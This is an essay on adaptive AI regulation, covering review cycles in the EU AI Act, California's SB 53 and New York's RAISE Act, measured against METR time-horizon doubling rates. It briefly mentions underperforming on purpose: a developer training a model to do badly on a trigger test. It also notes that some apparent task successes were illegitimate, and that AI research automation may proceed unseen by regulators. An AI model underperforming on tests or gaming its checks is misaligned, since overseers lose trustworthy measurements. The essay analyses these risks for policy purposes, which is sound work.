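# The assumption of gradual progress in adaptive AI regulation

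## What does learn-as-you-go AI regulation assume?

Adaptive regulation means writing rules and expecting to revise them as evidence arrives. Officials reassess some rules at a fixed interval, called the review cycle, while others change when a stated condition is met. Governments have taken this approach to artificial intelligence largely because nobody can confidently predict what the most capable systems will do in a few years, so rules that officials can correct seem safer than rules they must get right the first time.

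The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to help developers meet their legal duties, works this way. Its safety and security chapter applies only to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to the European Commission, its AI Office will review the code at least every two years, but the models change within months. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, added five successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, between August 2025 and April 2026.

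The official's review works only if AI capability rises slowly and visibly enough for institutions to observe it and change the rules in time. This premise is the gradual-progress assumption, and a government can depend on it without writing it down.

### Why lawmakers choose rules they can revise

The political scientist Charles Lindblom made the classic defence of small steps in *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959). He imagined an administrator in charge of inflation policy. The administrator could list every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, work out how much of one is worth giving up for another, and then compare every possible policy, including abolishing markets. Nobody has the knowledge to do this. Alternatively, the administrator could pick a simple goal, such as keeping prices level, and ignore most of the other values for the moment.

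Lindblom thought that policymakers avoid serious lasting mistakes by moving in small steps. He gave four reasons, in a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020). Policymakers learn from past steps what similar steps will probably do. They don't have to attempt big jumps that require predictions no one knows enough to make. They can test the predictions behind each step when they take the next one. And they can often fix an error fairly quickly, and more quickly than if the steps were large and far apart.

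Learn-as-you-go regulation works best when the thing being regulated stays fairly similar from one step to the next. Inflation in 1960 was the same kind of problem as in 1959, so a year's experience with it was useful. If a technology changes fundamentally between steps, a small change to the rule may fall far short of what is needed.

The Collingridge dilemma is a difficulty that Lindblom's administrator did not face. David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology in the 1970s and 1980s, wrote in 1980 that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is plain, people have built their businesses and habits around the technology, and change has become slow and expensive.

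Collingridge's answer owed much to Lindblom, as Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He argued that since society will make mistakes about technology, it should prefer choices where it can find a mistake soon and fix it cheaply. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle, and he advised against any decision that society cannot take in small steps. That advice is hard to apply to AI, because developers put very large sums into specialised computing centres before anyone knows what the resulting model can do.

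In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that lawmakers do not have to choose between bad early rules and dangerous waiting, because they can amend the rules they pass. They concede that this is hard in practice, since governing institutions tend to prefer stability to revision. Schrepel (2025) argues more bluntly in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* that the EU's digital laws have review clauses but little capacity to respond to what a review finds.

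The wider record is not encouraging either. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched for American programmes that update old rules as knowledge changes. To count as "planned adaptation", a programme had to commit in advance to re-examining the policy from scratch and systematically gather new facts for that purpose. Of the 32 federal initiatives they collected, five qualified. Six of the rejected cases were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that agencies had carried out any of them. Some other agencies changed rules without learning anything first, or studied their rules but did not change them.

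The best-developed of the surviving programmes is the US one for air quality. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six common pollutants, and since the late 1970s the law has required a scientific review of each limit every five years. EPA staff first write a long summary of all the research on a pollutant's health effects, and a committee of outside scientists checks it. Policy officials wait for that check before considering whether to recommend a new limit to the head of the agency. This keeps the people who assess the evidence somewhat separate from the people who decide what to do about it.

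The EPA has often missed its five-year deadline for reviews, and it began several only after lawsuits and court orders. Even so, the programme has changed a lot, with some limits becoming stricter and others looser. For airborne particles, regulators first worried about visible smoke, then about particles under 10 micrometres across, then about those under 2.5, as studies tied the smaller ones to worse health effects. Congress also paid for research timed to inform the coming reviews.

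So a slow and often late review can work. But the EPA was regulating particles, and a particle of a given size affects the lungs in much the same way as it did five years earlier. Only the scientists' knowledge changed. McCray and colleagues even suggest that a cycle longer than five years might be adequate. AI systems change along with the knowledge about them, so an official who reviews a rule late may be learning about models that people have stopped using.

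### Finding the assumption a plan rests on

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method for identifying premises of this kind. The research institute RAND developed it for the US Army, whose planners were trying to look 30 years ahead by extending current trends, which are a poor guide in very uncertain times. The RAND team instead started with an existing plan and asked what had to be true of the future for it to make sense.

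The first task is to list those assumptions and identify the load-bearing ones, whose failure would force a change of plan. The second is to identify the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could break within the period the plan covers. *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar's later book on the method, uses the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The assumption that the guest is free on Friday is load-bearing. It is also vulnerable if the dinner is a first date, but fairly safe if it is for a spouse's birthday.

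An assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable calls for three precautions. A signpost is an observable event or measurement showing that the assumption is weakening, such as a forecast of rain on the morning of the dinner. A shaping action is a step to keep the assumption true, such as taking an unreliable car to a mechanic. A hedging action is a step taken now to limit the damage if the assumption fails anyway, such as asking the neighbour today whether you could borrow their car on Friday. Dewar finds that planners think of shaping actions more easily, which is unsurprising, since hedging means planning as though the assumption had already failed.

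The RAND team wanted signposts to be unambiguous and not the product of an attempt to mislead. A government can go further and set a trigger, which is a signpost value fixed in advance at which it will take a stated action. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes statutes built partly on triggers, such as a ban on training models with material about human psychological weaknesses once AI reaches a set level of performance.

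Familiar assumptions are the easiest to miss. Late in 2000 Dewar's team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that the firm's plans appeared to assume an endless boom. The remark took the planner aback, and the market turned before the company had properly considered a downturn. (This is an anecdote from the method's inventor. The RAND team admitted that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works.)

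Learn-as-you-go regulation depends on the assumption that AI progress is gradual. If capability rises too fast for a review to catch, or rises where reviewers cannot see it, running the same review more carefully would not help much. The government would need a different plan, perhaps with powers that officials can use between reviews, or limits on how fast developers may proceed.

The assumption is also vulnerable if something could plausibly break it. One candidate is a capability jump, a one-off gain far above the earlier trend. Another is sustained acceleration, a lasting rise in the rate of progress. A regulator might be able to catch up after a jump, if the harm in the meantime was bearable. Under sustained acceleration, there may be no slower period in which to catch up.

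### Three parts that can fail separately

"Gradual" is too loose a word to test. The assumption holds three claims:

1. Capability changes slowly relative to the response lag, which is the total time from a change in capability to a changed rule being in force and obeyed.
2. The regulator can see the change.
3. Early mistakes are reversible.

Under a hypothetical rule, developers cannot sell a model until they have tested whether it can break into computer networks. The regulator reviews the list of tests every two years.

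This rule can fail simply because AI improves faster than the regulator can respond, even if developers report every result promptly, all the damage so far is repairable and the regulator makes no error of judgement. For example, models might go from spotting simple flaws to carrying out whole break-ins within six months. The regulator might notice at once but take eighteen months to draft new tests, adopt them and get developers to comply. By then, the tests would fit a model that nobody uses any more, though a faster regulator might have coped.

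AI capability could rise gradually over five years, slowly enough for the regulator to keep up easily, while the strongest model runs only inside the company that built it. Because the tests apply to models on sale, they would miss that model. Each review would turn up nothing alarming, and the rule would stay the same.

Suppose instead that progress is slow and public, but the rule allows developers to publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with suitable hardware run it. The regulator later recognises this as a mistake and forbids it before the next model is released, but thousands of people already have copies of the last one.

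The claims about speed and visibility overlap a little. The response lag starts when capability changes, not when somebody notices, so poor visibility makes the lag longer. To separate the two claims, one can assume the regulator learns of the change immediately and ask whether it could still respond in time. If it couldn't, better monitoring would not fix the problem.

Reversibility gets less attention than speed, I think undeservedly so would be the regulator's complaint after the fact.

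Regulators tend to discover only afterwards which mistakes they cannot undo. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson describes how environmental regulation usually lags behind the technology. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up later. Parson counts this pattern as a success only where the environment does not collapse suddenly or suffer irreversible damage before the controls catch up. Collingridge's dilemma adds a political version of the problem, in which changing the rule would stop the harm, but too many people now depend on the technology for the change to pass.

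Even when progress is fast, a revisable rule is probably better than a fixed one in most cases. But revision may not be enough by itself, and a government that expects to correct its mistakes later may accept weaker rules at the start.

### What a regulator can measure

How much change a regulator sees depends on how it measures AI capabilities. The most common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that testers use to compare models. Once the best models score close to full marks, a benchmark can no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one. A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, so testers can keep comparing models as newer benchmarks replace older ones.

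A time horizon measures an AI model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, on the original task set, the 50% time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

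A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people; the model usually finishes them much faster. It does not mean that the model can do every two-hour job. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's time horizons also show that AI progress can become harder to track even when people are watching it closely. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not promise to cover every notable model. Its record listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a time-horizon estimate.

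Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before the model exists, which makes it convenient for lawmakers. The European Commission explains that, under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. But compute is an input, so if developers get more capability from the same amount of it, a regulator watching compute alone will miss the gain.

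AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. Its most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, which then improve theirs, with little or no human work. Such automation could weaken the claims about both speed and visibility, because it might speed up progress and because much of the work would happen inside companies, before outsiders have a product to test.

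## Where do AI laws rely on gradual progress?

The assumption of gradual progress in an AI law lies in its revision clauses, which determine who must notice a change in the technology, who may amend a rule in response, and how long that takes.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's law, by far the largest of the three, bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

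### The EU's yearly check leaves out general-purpose models

Under *Article 112* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must assess every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether the high-risk list needs whole new areas and whether supervision needs strengthening. It must also assess by then whether its AI Office has enough powers and staff. The first review of the whole Act is due in August 2029, with further reviews every four years.

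The yearly check covers what people use AI for but not the duties on developers of general-purpose models, even though those models' capabilities change fastest. Unless the Commission acts sooner, the first scheduled review of those duties is in August 2029, four years after they began to apply.

The Commission can change some parts of the Act between reviews without a new law, by adopting a delegated act, which is a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lists what the Commission may change this way, including the high-risk uses, the compute threshold for general-purpose models and the technical documents that developers must keep.

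The list does not include the set of banned practices or the core duties on developers of the most capable models, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. Changing either takes a new EU law, which the Commission must propose and Parliament and the Council must both pass.

### A threshold that officials know is out of date

The compute threshold is the best test so far of how fast the European Commission can use its own powers. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is normally classified as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend this threshold "when necessary" to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but it sets no fixed interval for doing so.

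New models that cross the threshold are easy to notice because their developers must report them. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also apply the label to a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. This power is useful because it needs no change to the rules, but someone must first find out that a smaller model is unusually capable.

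Work on updating the threshold has gone slowly. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments that September on its plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher figure, to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed the review among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April the Commission still had not committed to a change, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. In late July 2026, the threshold in the Act was still 10^25.

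A year passed even though experts and governments had asked for the change, it needed no new law, and the formal objection period is three to six months. Most of the response lag was time spent deciding, which the Act does not limit.

In this case the delay is probably not very dangerous. An outdated threshold covers too many models, which costs companies money and leaves the AI Office with fewer staff per model, but it still covers the strongest ones. A delay would be worrying if developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute and the Commission had to lower the threshold against the wishes of the companies it would newly cover.

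The code of practice has a shorter review cycle of at most two years, and the 2026 amendments simplified the procedure for approving it and any revised version. The Commission could previously approve a code through a formal implementing act, but now it only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. A developer who follows the code still gets no legal presumption of compliance.

### The dates moved, mostly backwards

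The response lag lasts until companies obey a new rule, which can take years. The Commission proposed the AI Act's high-risk rules in 2021. They were due to apply to listed uses, such as hiring, from August 2026, but the July amendments moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The main reason was that the technical standards were late. Companies need these standards because they spell out how to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and were still working on the rest. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

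Lawmakers had already decided what they wanted, but the arrangements needed to support the law still took years, so the delay had little to do with surprises in AI. A regulator who spots a new danger and immediately writes a good rule could face the same delay.

### California and New York leave changes to legislators

California's SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have extra duties, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review recent evidence every year and recommend whether to update these definitions.

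Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions, and the Legislature has to adopt them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out. Earlier drafts let the state's Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation, but a committee analysis from the California State Assembly confirms that lawmakers replaced this power with the department's yearly report.

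The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025 gives officials less power to keep pace with AI than the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which he vetoed a year earlier. That bill would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation. Yet when Newsom vetoed it, he commented that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", as quoted in another California State Assembly analysis.

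New California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year. If a capability jump came in February 2027, just after the first report, the next recommendation would be due by January 2028, and a new definition would usually apply from January 2029. Legislators can act faster, since they don't need a recommendation and can make a law effective immediately with a two-thirds vote.

An outdated definition also does less damage in California than it might elsewhere, because SB 53 mostly requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. A developer can revise its framework whenever it learns something new, and must review it at least once a year. The law therefore relies on the companies to notice changes and respond to them, while the state monitors them through the reports it receives.

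Some of those reports concern models that nobody outside the company can use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". This may be the law's most valuable clause for a regulator worried about how much it can see inside companies, although the developers do the assessing.

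SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. From 2027, the emergency office must publish an anonymized summary of the incidents each year.

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, but kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and report every year. As in California, the statute itself defines which companies the law covers.

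| Law | What is due | When | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Check of banned practices and high-risk uses | Every year | Commission, for uses within the listed areas; new EU law for bans |
| EU AI Act | Report on new high-risk areas and on supervision | August 2028, then every four years | New EU law |
| EU AI Act | Review of the whole Act | August 2029, then every four years | New EU law for most changes |
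| EU AI Act | Update of the 10^25 threshold | "When necessary" | Commission, plus three to six months for objections |
| EU code of practice | Review of the code | At least every two years | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | First report of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |
| SB 53 | Advice on updating definitions | Every year from January 2027 | Legislature |
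| SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | State authorities |
| RAISE Act | Incident report | 72 hours | State authorities |

Incident reports arrive within hours or days of something going wrong, while changes to the rules take months or years. But if a model becomes much more capable and nothing bad happens for six months, developers have no incident to report during that time.

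### How ChatGPT broke the first draft of the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by purpose. A system for marking exams was high-risk, while a spam filter was not. Each developer could look up which duties applied. The drafters expected these categories to remain suitable as the technology changed.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when Parliament and the Council were still working on the AI Act. The model behind it could write a poem for one user and rank job applicants for the next, so its developer could not say which risk category it belonged to. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) describes how lawmakers responded by adding a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models, with training compute as the dividing line. In The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act*, the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel concludes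 that technology can break a law's design, however broad it is.

Europe may have been lucky with its timing, and the law might not have been able to absorb the same shock after adoption. A delegated act would not have been enough. The Commission could have used one to add more uses to the high-risk list, which would have covered a chatbot that ranks job applicants, but creating duties for the developer of the underlying model would have taken a new law.

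The 2026 amendments suggest that a new law is feasible. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, and they were in force by the end of July 2026. Lawmakers also used them to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, citing technological developments since the Act's adoption as a reason. Those bans have applied since 2 December 2026, about a year after the original proposal.

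Conditions were favourable, though. Few people will defend the practices that lawmakers banned, and much of the rest of the package postponed or lightened duties, as companies wanted. The approaching August deadline for the high-risk rules also gave everyone a reason to hurry. A new chapter of duties for the industry's most powerful companies would be harder to agree on.

The original redesign wasn't fast either. Developers of general-purpose models had no duties under the Act until August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission's powers to inspect models, restrict them and fine their developers began a year later, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An enforceable rule therefore took 44 months from ChatGPT's release, even though the Act was still a draft that lawmakers could amend for the first part of that time.

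Europe could have reopened the Act after adopting it, and probably would have, so it is too strong to say that an adopted law could not have been adapted to ChatGPT. But the easier case took more than three and a half years, and a redesign from scratch would probably not take much less without an emergency to speed it up.

### Would a faster Commission be enough?

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* compares eight EU digital laws on fourteen features that help a law adapt. Schrepel concludes from this comparison that EU law can detect a change but can't respond to it. About three-quarters of the laws require someone to collect data on their effects, but only the Commission can start a revision of any of the eight. Under the AI Act, a board of national representatives can recommend changes, but neither the board nor any national authority can force the Commission to consider one. Schrepel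 would let several bodies start a review once AI passes a threshold set in advance.

The history of the compute threshold fits this diagnosis well, but Schrepel overstates the case in places. The essay describes the Commission as free to propose revisions when technology changes, whereas under Article 112 it "shall, if necessary" do so. The practical difference is small, since the Commission judges what is necessary. The essay also describes the Commission as able to add high-risk uses to the list but never to remove them, although Article 7(3) of the Act allows removal.

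Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, raises a problem that quicker procedures would not solve. Leicht's *A Moving Target*, written in mid-2025, argues that lawmakers keep writing rules for the technical approach of the day. The AI Act first targeted finished systems with a set purpose. After the field moved to general-purpose models, lawmakers added compute thresholds and duties to meet before release. By then, developers were getting large gains by letting models compute for longer when answering, and they were updating models continually after release. Leicht thinks SB 1047 would have had the same trouble classifying the leading models if Newsom had signed it.

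This criticism applies only partly to the EU's threshold, which counts all the compute used in training, including the extra rounds that teach a model to reason at length. It doesn't count the compute a model uses afterwards to answer questions, so two models on the same side of the threshold can differ a great deal in what they can do, depending on how long their users let them run.

Leicht also doubts that regulators could see the next shift coming. Large computing centres are visible, but the same chips can serve many different approaches, and nobody could have predicted the move to reasoning models by looking at who owned the chips. Regulators could instead wait for effects on jobs or growth, or for actual harm. That works if the effects build up gradually. But AI systems might spend many months just short of some important ability until a fairly small improvement takes them past it.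 On this view, even steady technical progress could suddenly change what regulators have to deal with.

Legislators could respond by passing rules now that apply only once AI reaches a stated level. Leicht considers this elegant in theory but poor in practice. If the condition is vague, companies can't tell when the rules will apply to them. If it is a precise test score, a developer might train its model to do badly on the test. Politicians also get little credit for passing a law that has no immediate effect.

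Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively, but still supports rules that work for any technical approach, such as reporting duties, outside testing and whistleblower protection. Much of SB 53 consists of such rules. For example, a duty to report incidents makes sense however a model was built, but SB 53 imposes it only on developers whose training run used more than 10^26 operations.

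## How fast is too fast for a review cycle?

A review cycle is too slow if AI models have changed a great deal by the time a revised rule applies to them. How much they change depends on how long the response lag is and how quickly capability doubles.

The response lag is the time officials take to observe a change, decide what to do and enact a new rule, plus the time developers take to comply. If the lag is L months and capability doubles every d months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during it.

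Suppose a regulator takes four months to observe a change, twelve to decide and four to enact a rule, and developers need four more to comply. Over those 24 months, capability grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubles every four.

Capability growth compounds across the delays. If capability doubles every four months, it doubles while officials observe, grows eightfold while they decide, and quadruples before developers comply, for 64-fold growth in total. Cutting the decision from twelve months to four would reduce the total to 16-fold.

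A fixed review cycle can add to the lag. If officials consider changes only at reviews held every two years, a change that happens at a random time will wait a year on average.

A change in the pace of progress can also be slow to observe. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of 13 of its models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found a change of pace dating from February, nine months earlier. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same month. The faster progress METR estimated there began in October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Officials without inside access would have had METR's estimate only 13 months after that, and at a four-month doubling time, capability grows more than ninefold in 13 months.

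The formula also gives the longest lag a regulator can accept. If officials can tolerate fourfold growth before a new rule takes effect, they have two doublings, which is 14 months at the slower pace and eight at the faster one. Fourfold is an arbitrary limit, but for any limit, halving the doubling time halves the time they have.

### How fast are models improving now?

METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length of tasks frontier models can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months. The leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, about 17 times GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025, although METR changed its task set in between.

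Estimates of the doubling time have fallen since 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) compares the pace in 2024 and 2025, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's fit as of October 2026.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 (METR) | 7 months | 11 times |
| 2024 (Greenblatt) | 185 days | 15 times |
| January to August 2025 (Greenblatt) | 135 days | 43 times |
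| After 2023, as fitted by October 2026 (Metavert) | 129 days | 51 times |
| November 2026 report (Faisal) | 3.6 months | 102 times |

The last two rows don't show that progress sped up between October and November, because 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls within the 129-day figure's 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. Over a 24-month lag, that interval corresponds to between 25-fold and 130-fold growth.

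Even small errors in the doubling time matter here. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That is reassuring about the trend, but a four-month doubling time means 64-fold growth over two years, and a 10% error either way would make that as little as 44-fold or as much as 102-fold.

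The horizons of individual models are less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. A regulator may therefore know fairly well how fast models are improving, but not when they will reach a particular level.

The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, attributes much of it to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes. Developers could scale this up quickly while it used little of their computing power, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share. The essay predicts a return towards seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

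### What does the time horizon leave out?

A model with 64 times the time horizon isn't 64 times as capable, let alone 64 times as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

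The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR designs them so that someone with no background knowledge of a project could do them, and software can usually check the result. METR's *Notes* reports that roughly half of the code changes that passed one benchmark's automatic tests would not satisfy the software's maintainers. Metavert reports that, on the longest tasks in METR's previous set, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate.

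METR's November update added tasks that need more judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models are improving at this as well. A year earlier METR rated such work "clearly below the bar", while Claude Opus 5.5's work is now "borderline above" it. There are too few of these tasks to work out a doubling time.

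The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap with real work is very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on the tasks that employees actually give to AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. (The comparison converts scores on a capability index into time horizons, so some of the gap could come from the conversion.)

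If Naam is right, a regulator concerned with AI replacing office workers has more time than the table suggests. This is less reassuring for a regulator concerned with cyberattacks, because a break-in either succeeds or fails, which makes it more like METR's tasks than like typical office work.

### What if each doubling comes sooner than the last?

The formula so far assumes a constant doubling time, but AI research automation, for example, might keep shortening it.

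Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. The second takes 3.2 months and the third about 2.6. The first n doublings together take 20 × (1 − 0.8^n) months, so the number of doublings after t months is ln(1 − t/20) / ln(0.8).

| Months | Doublings, steady | Growth, steady | Doublings, accelerating | Growth, accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
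| 6 | 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.6 | 3.0 times |
| 12 | 3 | 8 times | 4.1 | 17 times |
| 18 | 4.5 | 23 times | 10.3 | about 1,300 times |
| 20 | 5 | 32 times | no limit | infinite |

The formula reaches infinity at 20 months, which no real process can do, because its doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time. By month 18 the next doubling would take only 12 days, while the largest training runs take three to four months, according to outside estimates noted in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). Developers can overlap their runs and improve a model after its main training, so doublings could be shorter than a training run. But the time needed to build computing centres and run experiments would at some point slow the process down.

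The slowdown might come too late to help the regulator. If no doubling could take less than two months, capability would still grow about 1,100-fold in 24 months, compared with 64-fold under steady growth.

Early on, steady and accelerating growth are almost impossible to tell apart. After six months they differ by about 7%, far less than the error in measuring a single model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's best estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, from tests in early 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even after a year, the accelerating curve is only about twice as high as the steady one, a difference that would still fit within an interval that wide.

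Better tests would help, and METR's new set includes much longer tasks. But most of its human completion times are estimates, and Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that long tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check. With a 24-month lag, a regulator would be too late even if it recognised the acceleration on the first day, because its rule would take effect four months after the formula reached infinity.

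### Different kinds of growth need different responses

Capability can grow too fast for a review cycle even if the growth rate stays constant. If capability doubles every four months and a regulator has a 24-month lag, the models a rule governs will be 64 times as capable as the models it was written for. Because this gap is predictable, officials can write rules for the models they expect when the rules take effect. They can also remove delays from their own procedures.

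After a capability jump, progress returns to its old doubling time. With four-month doublings, an eightfold jump puts models 12 months ahead of the earlier trend, and they stay that far ahead. Temporary powers might cover the gap while officials revise the rules. A plateau does not rule out a later jump. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argues that a plateau makes policymakers complacent while computing power keeps getting cheaper, so the progress that follows can be explosive.

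Sustained acceleration lowers the doubling time permanently, so temporary powers aren't enough. The fall from seven months to about four looks sustained so far. A regulator that accepted 11-fold growth over a 24-month lag would now have to make every response in under 14 months to stay within that limit.

When acceleration compounds, as in the 20-month example, the doubling time keeps falling, so any fixed lag eventually becomes too long. Reviewing the rules more often only delays the problem. Officials would have to decide in advance what happens when capability reaches a given level, or limit the pace of development.

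The evidence often fits more than one of these descriptions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seemed to make six months of progress in two on the company's own capability index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that transfer to much longer tasks, and AI speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd thought the first two most plausible, but wanted to see whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. Waiting for those releases is sensible for a forecaster, but it lengthens the regulator's observing stage.

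Later data from Anthropic hasn't settled the matter. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated capabilities there had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a substantial jump with Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well. If that's right, a jump and sustained acceleration happened together, and the regulator would need both temporary powers and a shorter lag.

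The answer can also depend on what officials measure. OpenAI's November data tracked pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding years. Yet two capability indices showed no change in trend at that point, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then caught up all at once, which would make the faster fall in loss a one-off.

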